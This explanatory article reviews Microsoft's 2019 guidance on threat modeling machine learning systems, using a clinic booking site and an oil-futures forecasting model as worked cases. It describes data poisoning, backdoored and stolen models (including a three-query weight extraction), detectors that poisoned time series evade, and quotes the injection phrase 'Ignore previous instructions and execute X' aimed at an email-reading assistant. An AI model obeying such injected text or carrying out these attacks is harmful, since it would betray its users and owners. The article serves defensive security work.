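# Microsoft's guidance on threat modeling machine learning systems and their data dependencies

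## Threat modeling before machine learning, and why Microsoft extended it

Threat modeling is a structured way of examining a system's design to find what could go wrong and decide what to do about it. Microsoft has had a written method for it since 1999. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) extended that method to machine learning, in which a program's behavior comes from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. Microsoft still listed the document among its security engineering resources in 2026. It was written for reviewers who already worked under Microsoft's security process, and it explains little of that process. Readers who don't know the process will find the guidance hard to follow and its additions even harder to judge.

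### The Security Development Lifecycle

The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) is a set of security practices that Microsoft requires of teams building software. It grew out of the company's early trouble with insecure products. In January 2002, Bill Gates sent an email that set off a company-wide program called Trustworthy Computing. A University of Wisconsin course text, *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), treats the email as the turning point. Engineers first acted on Gates's challenge while developing Windows Server 2003, and that work became a template for the SDL. In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Steve Lipner, who directed program management for Trustworthy Computing, dates the SDL's launch to July 2004.

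The SDL has been mandatory company policy since that year, according to Microsoft's short guide to it. Michael Howard writes in *How Do They Do It?* that it aims to reduce the number of security defects in design and code, and the severity of those that remain. Its practices cover requirements, design, implementation, verification, release and support. In 2023 alone, Microsoft added six requirements, retired six and made major updates to 19.

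Threat modeling is part of the SDL's design phase. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* defines it as a methodical review of a design or architecture to find and correct security problems at that level. The practice is older than the SDL. Adam Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) traces the written method to a 1999 internal memo and notes that people at the company had modeled threats before anyone formalized the practice.

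### Four steps on a small web application

Threat modeling has four basic steps: a team draws the system, lists what can go wrong, decides what to do about each item, and checks the work. Microsoft's current explanation, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, recommends at least two hours for the meeting. Getting everyone to agree on how the system works usually takes the first hour.

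A data flow diagram shows a system's processes, its data stores, the outside parties and the data moving between them. For example, in a diagram of a clinic's booking website, the patient's browser sends login details and booking requests to a web server. The server reads and writes records in a database, then sends a page back. Each arrow's label gives the kind of data and the protocol.

The team then adds trust boundaries, usually drawn as dashed red lines, to mark where data or control passes between parts of the system that deserve different degrees of trust. One runs between the browser and the server, because the patient controls the browser and can send the server anything, regardless of what the booking form appears to allow. Another might run between the server and the database. When a request crosses a boundary, the system often needs to check who sent it and what that person is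 allowed to do, and the server may have to validate or reject the data.

To list what can go wrong, the team goes through the diagram with STRIDE, a prompt list of six threat types whose initials make up the name. It comes from the 1999 memo. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, proposed it for use on all Microsoft products during design. On the clinic's site the six types might turn up like this:

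| Threat type | Meaning | On the clinic's site |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Making a false claim of identity | A stranger logs in with a patient's stolen password |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorization | A patient edits the appointment number in a request and moves someone else's booking |
| Repudiation | Denying an action one took | A patient denies canceling a visit, and the clinic kept no log |
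| Information disclosure | Leaking sensitive data | The server sends one patient's record to another |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | A script floods the server until nobody can book |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one was not given | A patient reaches the staff page and can edit the schedule |

The prompt list exists because most of the people in a threat modeling session are not security specialists. Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007) presents a chart the company used to teach developers, testers and program managers how to get from a diagram to a set of threats. Many of them had some exposure to security but did not know its vocabulary.

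The team then uses ordinary engineering to decide how to respond. The server can confirm that a booking belongs to the logged-in patient before changing it, and it can keep a log of cancellations. A partial defense is still useful if it makes an attack harder or gives the defenders more time. The team records each threat and its remedy as a work item, and a tester later sends a request with an altered appointment number to check that the server refuses it.

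Some security flaws still get through. Microsoft rates the severity of reported flaws using a table called a bug bar, so that the people handling reports know which to fix first.

Microsoft recommends STRIDE for novices but warns that it may miss design flaws that only turn up when a team thinks like an attacker. It also wants teams to challenge their own assumptions, such as that every logged-in user means well or that no open-source component contains malicious code. Microsoft acknowledges that a team is unlikely to think of every technical threat on its own, so engineers have to study the attacks known in their field. In 2019, web developers had decades of such material to learn from, while security engineers reviewing machine learning products mostly had research papers written for other researchers.

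### What changes when behavior comes from data

A spam filter is a simple example of the machine learning pipeline. The first stage is data collection, in which the email provider gathers messages that users have marked as spam or legitimate. During training, an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the filter's output matches the users' labels closely enough. The weights are stored in a model file, which engineers can copy, sell or download like any other file. The last stage is inference, in which the provider runs the trained model on a new message to classify it.

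Attackers can target each stage of machine learning development. In a community post on protecting AI workloads, Microsoft lists poisoned data and weak records of the data's origin among the risks at collection, when data may come from business applications, partners or the open web. Tampering during data preparation can escape standard validation. During training, attackers may steal models or compromise computers. *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, similarly lists training data, inference data, prompts, telemetry and the models themselves as concerns for defenders, in addition to the usual software.

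The deeper difference is that anyone who can write to the spam filter's training data can change the program. Nobody wrote a rule saying which messages are spam. The filter learned that from the messages and stores it in its weights. On the clinic's site, a programmer wrote the rule about who may move a booking, and changing it requires access to the source code. A patient who books a visit adds a row to a database but leaves the program unchanged.

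Microsoft (2026) concludes that training data and model weights need the same level of protection as source code. In its example, an attacker poisons the training data of a login system that recognizes images, so that the model accepts a picture of a raccoon wearing a monocle. That picture then opens every account, even if the password checks are flawless.

Data is hard to guard as if it were source code because many datasets are open by design. Microsoft had pointed out in a February 2019 post that attackers don't need to break into a dataset if they are free to contribute to it. Over time, low-confidence malicious data can become high-confidence trusted data if there is enough of it and it is correctly formatted.

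The older method fits badly here. The clinic's server can reject a date of birth that is not a date, but a spam message marked as legitimate is a well-formed record, and the person who marked it was allowed to do so. Microsoft defines tampering as *unauthorized* modification of data, so this authorized act does not strictly fit that category. A reviewer who stretched the definition to include it would still have to know that the "not spam" button belongs on the diagram as a way into the program. STRIDE can therefore accommodate such a threat, but only if the reviewer already knows about it.

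Four kinds of attack come up often in this field. Data poisoning means altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants or performs worse. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a model give a wrong output. For example, a spammer might reword a message a little at a time until the filter lets it through. A backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger chosen by an attacker. A customer may end up with one by hiring a dishonest firm to train a model. Prompt injection means placing text in a language model's input that the model follows as an instruction, even though the source of the text has no authority to instruct it.

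Microsoft's example of prompt injection is a command of the form "Ignore previous instructions and execute X". If the clinic added an assistant that reads incoming email and can change bookings, a stranger could email it such a command, and the assistant might act on it. Marshall and colleagues covered the other three attacks in 2019 but not prompt injection.

### How the 2019 guidance arose

Microsoft had begun to set out the problem a year earlier, in a paper of December 2018 called *Securing the Future of AI and ML at Microsoft*. When Microsoft (2019) announced it on the company's security blog, it named the intended readers as leaders of security engineering across the industry. The paper was a statement of open problems. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020) lists the five engineering challenges in it:

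- building in resilience and discretion, especially for voice, gesture and video input
- recognizing bias
- telling malicious input from unexpected but innocent events
- building in forensic capability, so that engineers can reconstruct how a system reached a decision
- recognizing and protecting sensitive data even when people have not classed it as sensitive

Microsoft (2024) describes the paper on its download page as "some early thinking", which seems fair. The paper explains well why engineers should worry, but offers less guidance on what to ask in a design review.

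AETHER, an internal Microsoft committee that advises the company's engineers on AI, turned this into something usable. Its name stands for AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research (Microsoft, *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think*, 2020). It has working groups on subjects such as fairness, reliability and sensitive uses of AI, and its working group on engineering practices produced the 2019 guidance. Andrew Marshall, Jugal Parikh, Emre Kiciman and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar wrote it. Marshall was a security program manager who worked across the company on problems that no single product group had the authority to solve, such as retiring old cryptographic protocols. His team also owned the SDL.

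Microsoft released the guidance in November 2019 with two companion documents, in collaboration with Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center. In its announcement, *Solving the challenge of securing AI and machine learning systems*, Microsoft said it was publishing because the field lacked a shared vocabulary, with terms differing across hundreds of research papers. One companion, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), provides the list of attacks around which the guidance is organized and counts more than 200 papers on deliberate attacks in two years. The other is a supplement to Microsoft's bug bar for sorting reports of machine learning flaws. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft had already changed its development process across the organization so that engineers had a threat model to work from before putting a machine learning system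 into production.

Marshall and colleagues wrote the guidance to help security engineers and data scientists, who rarely have each other's skills, hold "structured conversations" about the new threats without having to learn each other's trade. They intended it as a reference for security design reviews of products built around machine learning and products that depend on someone else's machine learning service. The first part, meant for both professions, lists questions to ask a product team. The second part describes the attacks and the defenses against them, mainly for the data scientists who may have to build those defenses. The guidance supplements the SDL. Marshall and colleagues treat ordinary software security as the foundation because, they say, neglecting it makes the new attacks easier.

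In *Threat Modeling for Adversarial ML* (2020), a Microsoft podcast episode, Marshall said that a great security engineer with 15 years of experience would most likely have no familiarity with data science. A colleague of his called the rare people with both skills "platinum unicorns". *AI Security Engineering*, a talk by Marshall, Parikh and Rojas at the 2020 RSA security conference, divided the problem by job: how a security engineer protects a service against these threats, how a data scientist even detects them, and how a first responder decides which reports matter most.

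The podcast also helps explain why Microsoft published a document for teams to discuss instead of a tool to run. Marshall said that automatic detection of these attacks was primitive or nonexistent, and that a team that needed a defense would probably have to design one for its own service. He wanted machine learning platforms to work like Microsoft's Visual Studio, which adds a set of protections to ordinary code when a developer compiles it, even if the developer doesn't know they are there. That was still a plan in 2020, so someone in the design review had to know what questions to ask.

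## The review questions added in 2019

Marshall and colleagues sort the 33 entries in the first half of the 2019 guidance under three instructions: assume that an attacker has already reached the training data and the company that supplies it, identify every way the product could harm customers, and identify every supplier and every front end. Most entries are questions, and ten have follow-ups. The heading describes the list as a new way of viewing trust boundaries, but no entry explains where to draw one, so reviewers have to draw the boundaries before they use the list.

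### A price model and its boundaries

In an example from Marshall and colleagues, a company trains a model on oil futures data scraped from a well-known and trusted website. An attacker breaks into the website by SQL injection, which means entering database commands in a web page that passes them to the database unchecked. The attacker can then alter the data at will, and the company keeps training the model on it.

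On Microsoft's podcast, Marshall said that a slightly different version of this had happened to a customer. The customer combined feeds from several trading institutions over a secure channel, and used the model to decide where to drill and whether to bet on prices rising or falling. An attacker contaminated one provider's data without taking its site down. The provider did not notice, and the customer made decisions such as drilling in the wrong place. Marshall named nobody, gave no figure for the loss and was vague even about the commodity ("Let's just say it was oil"). He did not know who the attacker was or whether the customer was the target. The account is only an anecdote, but the missing details do not affect how the attack works.

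Suppose the company's own system is simple. The website keeps prices in a database and shows them on public pages. Each night a scraper, a program that copies figures from web pages, fetches the day's prices over an encrypted connection and adds them to a price store. Once a week a training job reads the whole store and writes a new model file. A price service loads that file, reads the latest prices from the store and returns a forecast, along with a probability that the price will rise. The company's traders query the service, and so does a partner that shows the forecasts in its own app. On one line, the flow is:

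provider's database → provider's web page → scraper → price store → training job → model file → price service → traders and the partner's app

There are four trust boundaries. The first is inside the provider's site, between its web forms and its database. The attacker got through this one, and the company can neither see nor defend it. The second is between the provider's page and the scraper. The third belongs around the price store, since even a contractor with a database login could change what the model learns. The fourth is between the price service and its callers.

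A reviewer who handled this like the clinic's booking site would focus on the scraper, checking that the connection is encrypted, each price is a number and each date is a date. These checks pass both before and after the breach, since the altered prices come from the real site in the usual format. Marshall and colleagues have the reviewer assume that the provider, on the other side of that boundary, has already been breached, however good its reputation. They also include the price store and the machines that host it in the review. Adam Shostack, on Shostack + Friends Blog, thought this amounted to tracking all the boundaries and was puzzled that anyone would call it a change of view.

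### Questions about the training data

Marshall and colleagues ranked data poisoning as the greatest security threat in machine learning in 2019, because there was no standard way to detect or counter it and teams depended on uncurated public data. They first ask, "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" They then ask what telemetry, or automatic measurement, the team has to detect a skew in the data's quality.

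Reviewers ask this to find out whether anyone looks at the data after it arrives. "We use an encrypted connection" is a bad answer, because encryption only protects the data in transit. A good answer names what the team measures, what counts as abnormal and who gets the alert. For the price model, the team could measure the daily change in each contract and the gap between contracts for neighboring months. A data scientist has to pick the measures, because spotting abnormal data requires knowing its statistical norms, and an engineer has to keep the alert running.

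This would catch an attacker who makes large changes, but not one who makes small ones. For example, in EIA's *NYMEX Futures Prices*, a free table from the US Energy Information Administration, the nearest crude oil contract stood at $85.56 a barrel on April 5, 2024. A scraped price of $855.60 would trigger an alarm, but $84.90 would not, and a long run of such small changes could still train the model on a pattern that never existed.

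Experiments on other kinds of data suggest that this is a real weakness. In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) altered 3 percent of the time points in public datasets of traffic, weather and power-equipment readings. Models trained on the altered data forecast normally until a short planted pattern appeared in their input, and then their forecasts moved toward the shape the attacker had chosen. Two anomaly detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65 at finding the alterations, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Lin and colleagues argue that people would probably do no better, because reading a time series takes specialist knowledge. In *Beyond Immediate Activation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the attacker also choose when the false forecast would begin, and a detector scored about 0.5 on three traffic datasets. A lack of alerts from a monitor is therefore weak evidence that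 the data is clean, although neither team used prices and both planted a backdoor, whereas the futures attacker could simply corrupt the data.

A monitor can also raise a false alarm. In early April 2026, according to EIA, the spot price of Brent crude rose to more than $25 a barrel above the nearest futures contract. A skew monitor could reasonably have flagged that as tampering. NSA (2025), guidance on AI data from the US National Security Agency, other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the rule of thumb that gradual change is more likely to be ordinary drift and abrupt change more likely to be an attack. That rule fits oil prices poorly, because they can change abruptly without any tampering.

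A second source would help more than a more sophisticated monitor. For data crawled from the web, the NSA recommends relying on agreement between many sites, so that an attacker would have to poison a large number of them. This method suits futures prices well because every reliable site should show the same closing price for the same contract. In Marshall's account, the customer already took feeds from several institutions and only one was bad, so if the feeds overlapped, the customer could have spotted the difference by comparing them. Oddly, none of the 33 entries calls for a second source, although a later question about how the team verifies its providers might lead a reviewer to the idea. Second sources can also disappear, as with the free EIA table, which has no futures prices after April 5, 2024.

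Several questions concern provenance. Marshall and colleagues ask where the data comes from, who can contribute to it, and whether the team could trace a problem back to the moment it entered the dataset. They sensibly add, "If not, is that a problem?" It may not be for a student project. For the price model, the engineer who runs the scraper can provide a good answer by storing a dated copy of every night's scrape with the page's address and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

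*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021), from Microsoft Research, proposed a fuller version. Whoever creates a dataset, a piece of training software or a model signs a manifest that contains its hashes and can link to the components used to make it. The next user checks the signatures and hashes before training, and can follow the links back to the original sources. Stokes and colleagues preferred this to statistical detection, which raises false alarms and misses some attacks.

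Signed manifests would reveal whether an intruder had edited the price store after the scrape. They would not detect the SQL injection, because the provider would unknowingly sign and publish the altered prices. NSA makes a similar point about content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits and do not by themselves show that the content is true. Dated copies would help if the attacker rewrote old prices as well as new ones. Past closing prices should not change, so the company could scrape the old pages again and compare them with its copies. NSA recommends repeat scraping of this kind to people who curate datasets.

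Marshall and colleagues also ask whether online data providers have a way of reporting a compromise to their customers, and then "Are they even capable of that?" Whoever manages the supplier should know the answer, but when the data is scraped, nobody manages the supplier, and the website may not know that the company exists. The provider in Marshall's account did not know about the breach, so even a good notification clause would have gone unused. The question is still worth asking because it keeps the team from counting on a warning.

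A separate entry covers training data that users supply, as they do for the spam filter. The follow-up questions are about how the team validates this data and whether it documents the data along the lines of Datasheets for Datasets, a proposed standard form for describing a dataset. The price model has no users who supply training data, but an attacker who gets into the provider's database can contribute to it. The answer to the question about who can contribute therefore has to cover more than the people with permission.

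Two entries are about noticing trouble after release. The first is whether the team could explain a sudden drop in the model's confidence, and the second is how it would notice outputs that are wrong but cause no error. The second fits the futures case better. Marshall described the tainted data as having become "trusted high confidence garbage", so an alarm on low confidence might never have gone off. The data scientist would look for silent errors by comparing each forecast with the price that followed. But if that price also comes from the breached website, the check is circular and the model may look excellent. The traders have independent figures because they know what they paid, so a good answer needs somebody who is neither a security engineer nor a data scientist.

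The recovery questions are whether, after a successful attack, the team can quarantine the bad data and retrain, and whether it can go back to an earlier version of the model. The most convincing answer is a rehearsal in which the team picks a date, removes everything one provider supplied after it, retrains and reports how long that took. Going back to an earlier model is quicker, but it only helps if that model is older than the breach. If a team retrains weekly and a breach goes unnoticed for four months, about 17 model files are tainted, and a team that kept only the last five has no clean model to restore. NSA wants the data store to be append-only where feasible, with every change saved as a new entry, so that the clean prices are kept alongside the altered ones.

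One of the best questions is "How would you attack your sources of training data to harm a competitor?" Answering it requires no tools or records. A trader would see in about a minute that the target is the website everyone scrapes.

### Actions that could harm customers

The second instruction is about what the product does with the model's output. Marshall and colleagues say a product faces a catastrophic risk in any scenario that someone could misuse to harm users physically or psychologically. They count leaks of customers' data among these risks. Their examples include a self-driving car that ignores a stop sign and a conversational bot that an attacker turns against ordinary users.

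Microsoft had already named abuse, trolling and extraction as dangers to AI products in its February 2019 post, and most of the eight questions are about one of them. They include what trolling looks like for the product and how the team would respond, what it would take to make the service lock out legitimate users, whether someone could use the model to work out if a particular person was in the training data, and what happens if somebody copies the model. Shostack saw the influence of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post abuse.

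A product manager or the head of customer support can probably answer most of the questions, but only a data scientist could say whether the team trains with adversarial examples (inputs built to fool the model) and how those examples affect its output. A good answer traces a specific wrong output through to its effect on a person. For example, if a model bans accounts for abusive language, trolls might teach it to treat an ordinary surname as a banned word. The team should be able to say how a customer with that surname would regain access to their account and how long that would take.

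Trolling barely applies to the price model, and oil prices contain no personal data. Copying matters more, because a rival with a copy of the model could anticipate the company's trades. The question closest to the breach is about data that is properly formatted but "overtly biased". The attacker's prices were properly formatted, but a competent attacker would not make their bias obvious.

The instruction to list the actions a product can cause is more useful than the questions under it. A team that follows it has to write down that a forecast may lead to a trade, a bid for drilling rights or a tip in the partner's app. The obvious next step is to ask which of these can happen without a person checking and how much money one forecast can move, but none of the eight questions covers either point. A limit on the size of any trade, or a second opinion before anyone bids for drilling rights,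 would have reduced the loss in Marshall's account even if nobody had found the bad data.

### Suppliers, borrowed models and training services

Marshall and colleagues want teams to identify every third party in the supply chain for data and training, "not just open source software, but data providers as well". This includes the futures website, which is easy to overlook as a dependency because a script reads it at night and nobody signed a contract for it. For each supplier, the team should say why it uses that supplier and how it verifies that the supplier is trustworthy. In the futures case, the team can only answer that the site is well known, and the site could keep that reputation for as long as the breach stayed hidden.

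The NSA advises data consumers to consider requiring providers to certify that their systems are free from known compromised data. Such a certificate might not have helped much in Marshall's account, because the provider knew of no compromised data and could have signed it honestly.

Writing the full list is difficult. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, writing for the software security group SAFECode, includes development tools, scripts, training datasets, machine learning libraries, pretrained weights and training hardware, and notes that the origin of open-source components is hard to trace. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) adds that an AI system's dependencies are increasingly spread across many places, often in the cloud. No one person in a company is likely to know them all. A data scientist knows which libraries and models the team downloaded, an engineer knows where they run, and whoever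 pays the invoices may know about a data subscription that the other two have forgotten. Despite these difficulties, the 2019 entry remains relevant. Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also treats tracking data sources and model origins as a key part of security.

Another question is whether the team uses pretrained models from outside or sends its training data to a company that trains models as a service. Suppose the futures company had started from a free forecasting model and rented a service to finish the training. Its diagram would then need two more suppliers. The free model might contain a backdoor. The service would see all the data and return a file of numbers that nobody at the company could check by reading. A good answer gives the exact source and version of the model, the tests the team ran on it and the data that left the company.

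The 2019 questions do not specify who approves a model or whether a bad answer should stop a release. Microsoft now goes further in its cloud security benchmark, which recommends that teams check a model's hash, scan it for backdoors and test it against adversarial inputs before they approve it. Different people should develop the model, review its security and deploy it, and the business owner should sign off. The review also has to cover the provenance of the training data.

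Ordinary software belongs on the list as well. *Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025) proposes sample malware that sits in the software library used to run a forecasting model and alters the model's inputs. The forecasts would then be wrong even if the training data and the model file were perfect.

Marshall and colleagues also suggest collecting news stories about attacks on similar products, because many attacks that work on one type of model also work on others. Anyone on the team can do this, but it probably would not have turned up the futures case. On the podcast, Marshall wondered who else had trained on the same data, perhaps hedge funds, and never found out.

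A few questions in this group are about measuring errors, including whether the team can track true and false positive rates across several models. For the price model, a false positive could be a predicted rise that never comes. If two models learn from different websites, a growing disagreement between them suggests that one has bad data. Models that learn from the same website will go wrong together, so the second model's data source matters more than simply having a second model.

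### Callers who are allowed in

Marshall and colleagues point out that many attacks on machine learning begin with legitimate access, so the usual identity and permission checks will not stop them. They describe this access as authenticated but "inappropriate", and concede that there is a gray area. Suppose the futures company's partner, which has a valid key to the price service, normally makes a few hundred queries a day. If it starts making ten thousand an hour with invented price histories, the checks will still accept its key.

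The questions about this boundary are spread across all three lists. Questions about confidence scores and input formats appear under poisoned training data, those about copying under customer harm, and those about partners under dependencies. A reviewer would do better to ask them together.

One set of questions covers which customers and partners have access, whether the team can revoke it promptly, and how the team would recover from malicious use. A good answer lists the key holders, the normal pattern of use for each, and how long it took to disable a key in the last drill. An operations engineer can usually supply this information. After the futures breach, the company would need the same ability to cut off access, to stop bad forecasts from reaching the partner's app.

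Marshall and colleagues also ask whether the model returns raw confidence scores. These matter because they reveal how the model works. Suppose the probability from the price service comes from logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant b and converts the total into a probability p. A caller can reverse the conversion:

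ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

There are three unknowns, so three queries are enough. With both inputs at 0, the service returns 0.5744, and the formula gives b = 0.30. With x₁ at 1 and x₂ at 0, it returns 0.7109. The total is then 0.90, so w₁ = 0.60. With x₁ at 0 and x₂ at 1, it returns 0.4750, which makes the total −0.10 and w₂ = −0.40. The caller now has the whole model. A larger model needs far more queries and its parameters are harder to solve for, but a caller can still record the answers and train an imitation on them.

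The recommended defense is to round the scores, since most legitimate callers do not need several decimal places. If the service rounds to one decimal place, it returns 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, and the same method gives b = 0.41, w₁ = 0.44 and w₂ = −0.41, a poor copy with one weight off by more than a quarter. Rounding only slows copying, because a patient caller can change the inputs little by little and note where the rounded score jumps. If the traders only need to know whether the price will go up or down, the best defense is to return no score. This decision needs a product manager to say what the callers need, as well as a data scientist who knows what the service returns.

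Microsoft still separates this kind of leak from ordinary ones. Its later severity classification for AI systems has a category for information that someone infers by using the model, for example through its legitimate interface. Reviewers judge these flaws by how accurate the inference can be. A leak from a misconfigured storage account counts as ordinary information disclosure.

Another question is whether the team has defined a well-formed input, and what it does with anything else. For the price service, a well-formed query could be a contract code, a date and twelve recent prices within set limits. The engineer who maintains the service should be able to produce that definition and show that the service rejects and logs everything outside it, including the zeros and ones in the copying example.

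Realistic numbers would pass a format check. Luszczynski altered the inputs of a stock forecasting model and doubled the slope of its forecast. The futures breach is therefore worse than the original example suggests. The price service takes its live inputs from the same website as its training data, so the attacker does not have to wait for the next training run to affect its output. A format check catches even less when a model accepts free text, because almost any sentence is well formed, including injected instructions, which the 2019 questions do not mention.

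The last concern at this boundary is a third party that builds its own product on top of the service, which Marshall and colleagues call a presentation layer or façade. Their example is an unscrupulous partner that uses a facial recognition service to make deepfakes. Although the partner hasn't broken into anything, Microsoft treats such a case as abuse, to be dealt with by taking down the account.

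The futures company's partner could cause trouble without being dishonest. The company's traders know that the forecasts are often wrong, but users of the partner's app may see only an arrow pointing up. After the breach, those users would be acting on false prices from a website, passed on through a company, without having heard of either. A good answer is to set out in the contract what each partner may build, give each partner its own key and name somebody who has looked at the finished product. This requires a lawyer or a sales manager as well as an engineer. The question's wording also needs adapting, since the original covers only harm to "Microsoft or its customers".

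### What a team of three could answer

The table applies some of the main questions to the breach and to the futures company's staff, assumed here to be a trader, a data scientist and an engineer.

| Question, in short | Effect on the futures breach | Could three people answer it well? |
|---|---|---|
| What telemetry would show a skew in the data? | Catches crude changes, misses subtle ones | Yes, with simple limits and charts |
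| How do you verify your data providers? | Catches it if the answer is a second source | Yes, if they can afford one |
| How would you notice wrong outputs that cause no error? | Catches it late, if the actual prices come from elsewhere | Yes, because the trader has them |
| Can you compare error rates across several models? | Catches it only if the models use different sources | Probably not |
| Can the provider report a compromise? | Catches nothing if the provider is unaware | They can ask, but a website may not reply |
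| Could you trace bad data to its arrival? | Limits the damage | Yes, with dated copies |
| Can you quarantine, roll back and retrain? | Limits the damage | Yes, if they keep old data and models |
| Can you revoke a partner's access promptly? | Limits the damage | Yes |
| Are your training algorithms mathematically resilient? | Might limit the damage | No |

The question about mathematical resilience is a research problem. A data scientist who uses an ordinary forecasting library could read the papers, but could not easily tell whether the results apply to their own model and data. The team can truthfully answer no if it then puts more work into recovery. The team also cannot inspect the provider's database or find out everything that went into a pretrained model.

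Marshall, describing a customer large enough to drill for oil, said that without automatic detection a team would not know anything was wrong "until it blows up in your face". NSA is stricter with organizations that lack the resources to check crawled data properly, and recommends that they not use it until they have some way to establish trust in it. For the three people, that probably means paying for a feed, which would come with a contract and somebody to call. But the customer in Marshall's account received its data over a secure channel and still trained on the attacker's prices, so the three people would want a second feed for comparison.

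## The eleven threats, their countermeasures and their severity ratings

The second half of the 2019 guidance is mainly for the person who has to fix the weaknesses found through the review questions, usually a data scientist. Its eleven entries follow the *Failure Modes* taxonomy. Most describe an attack, list countermeasures and give a severity on Microsoft's scale of Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. Each also has a "traditional parallel", the nearest equivalent in ordinary software security, so an engineer who has never heard of model inversion can see that it resembles a data leak.

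| Threat | What the attacker does | Traditional parallel | 2019 severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adversarial perturbation | Alters an input so that the model gets it wrong | Remote elevation of privilege if the attacker chooses the wrong answer; otherwise temporary denial of service | Critical; otherwise Important |
| 2. Data poisoning | Alters the training data | Trojaned host if targeted; denial of service against a high-value asset if indiscriminate | Critical if targeted; Important if indiscriminate |
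| 3. Model inversion | Reconstructs private training data through queries | Targeted, covert information disclosure | Important; Critical for sensitive or personal data |
| 4. Membership inference | Works out whether a record was in the training data | Data privacy | None |
| 5. Model stealing | Copies the model through queries | "Read-only tampering" or information disclosure, with a question mark | Important if security-sensitive; otherwise Moderate |
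| 6. Neural net reprogramming | Turns the model to a different task with a crafted query | Abuse of a service | Important to Critical |
| 7. Physical adversarial example | Fools the model with something in the real world, such as colored light on a stop sign | Elevation of privilege, remote code execution | Critical |
| 8. Malicious provider recovering data | Supplies an algorithm that leaks the customer's training data | Targeted information disclosure | Important for personal data; otherwise Moderate |
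| 9. Supply chain attack | Corrupts a shared pretrained model | App store unknowingly hosting malware | Critical |
| 10. Backdoored model | Trains a customer's model to get chosen inputs wrong | Compromised update mechanism or certificate authority | Critical |
| 11. Software dependency flaw | Exploits an ordinary bug in a library | Compromised open-source component, web server flaw | Up to Critical |

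The question mark in the fifth row is in the original. Marshall and colleagues evidently weren't sure what to compare model stealing with, and "read-only tampering" makes little sense, since tampering means changing something.

### Poisoned training data

Marshall and colleagues divide data poisoning by the attacker's goal. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants to cause specific mistakes. For example, someone submits antivirus software to a malware detector's training set as malware. The detector then starts flagging the program on customers' computers, which lose their protection. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker just wants to ruin the data. The oil futures breach is a slightly odd example of this, because anyone who can rewrite prices at will can also choose which mistakes to cause.

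Both have the same countermeasures. One is to measure the distribution of the training data daily and raise an alert when it shifts. For the malware detector, the team might track how many "malware" files each contributor submits. As with oil prices, this catches crude changes better than subtle ones.

Another countermeasure is to remove outliers, which assumes that poisoned samples look unusual. That assumption fails in the antivirus example, where the file is an ordinary program and only its label is wrong.

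In a third method, Reject on Negative Impact, the team trains one model without a new batch of data and one with it, then tests both on held-out examples whose labels it trusts. If the batch lowers accuracy by more than a set amount, the team discards it. For example, the team would reject 50 new messages marked "not spam" if adding them to the training data reduced the number of held-out messages a spam filter classified correctly from 970 to 910 out of 1,000.

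Suppose a poisoned batch makes the malware detector misclassify one antivirus program, which appears once among 1,000 held-out files. Accuracy drops by 0.1 percentage points, which could easily be chance, so the team accepts the batch. The method therefore suits indiscriminate poisoning much better than targeted poisoning, although Marshall and colleagues list it under the targeted kind. A team could improve it by keeping a separate test set of the programs for which a mistake would do the most harm.

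The list also includes bagging, in which a team trains several models on different random samples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. If an attacker contributes 10 of 10,000 records and each model trains on 500, about 60 percent of the models will have no poisoned records in their samples and should outvote the rest. If the attacker contributes 300 records, each sample will contain about 15 of them, and the vote will offer little protection.

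Finally, a team can choose a training algorithm whose results a few bad records cannot change much. The median is a simple example. If five sources give an oil price of $84, $85, $85, $86 and $860, the mean is $240 but the median is still $85. Marshall and colleagues cite a method for linear regression that first estimates the structure of the clean data and then removes records that don't fit it. The method has a mathematical bound on the remaining error, but a team would have to check that its own data meets the conditions for that bound.

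### Shared models, outside trainers and ordinary libraries

Training a large model from scratch takes more data and computing power than most companies have, so they download one that a bigger company has trained and adjust it. Marshall and colleagues mention ResNet, a Microsoft image recognition model, and the "model zoo" of Caffe, a machine learning framework, where people could download such models. An attacker who alters a model in the zoo reaches everyone who downloads it afterward. The comparison with an app store that unknowingly hosts malware works well because engineers already know that a well-known host does not guarantee a safe file.

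The main countermeasure is to use fewer outside models and datasets. This is sound advice, but it is hard to follow for the same reason companies download models in the first place. Marshall and colleagues also recommend including these dependencies in the threat model and using authentication, access control and encryption between a company's systems and the supplier's. Those controls can stop someone from swapping the file in transit. They don't protect against a model that was already compromised in the model zoo, and the entry has no step for testing a model after download.

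In the entry on backdoored models, the attacker is the outside service that trains the model. The service might tamper with the training data so that the model classifies a particular virus as harmless, and the customer's tests are unlikely to include that virus.

The parallels are a compromised update mechanism and a compromised certificate authority, an organization that vouches for the identity of websites. They help an engineer see the right response, which is to distrust everything a dishonest supplier has provided. Marshall and colleagues conclude that the customer can trust neither the model nor any training data the provider contributed.

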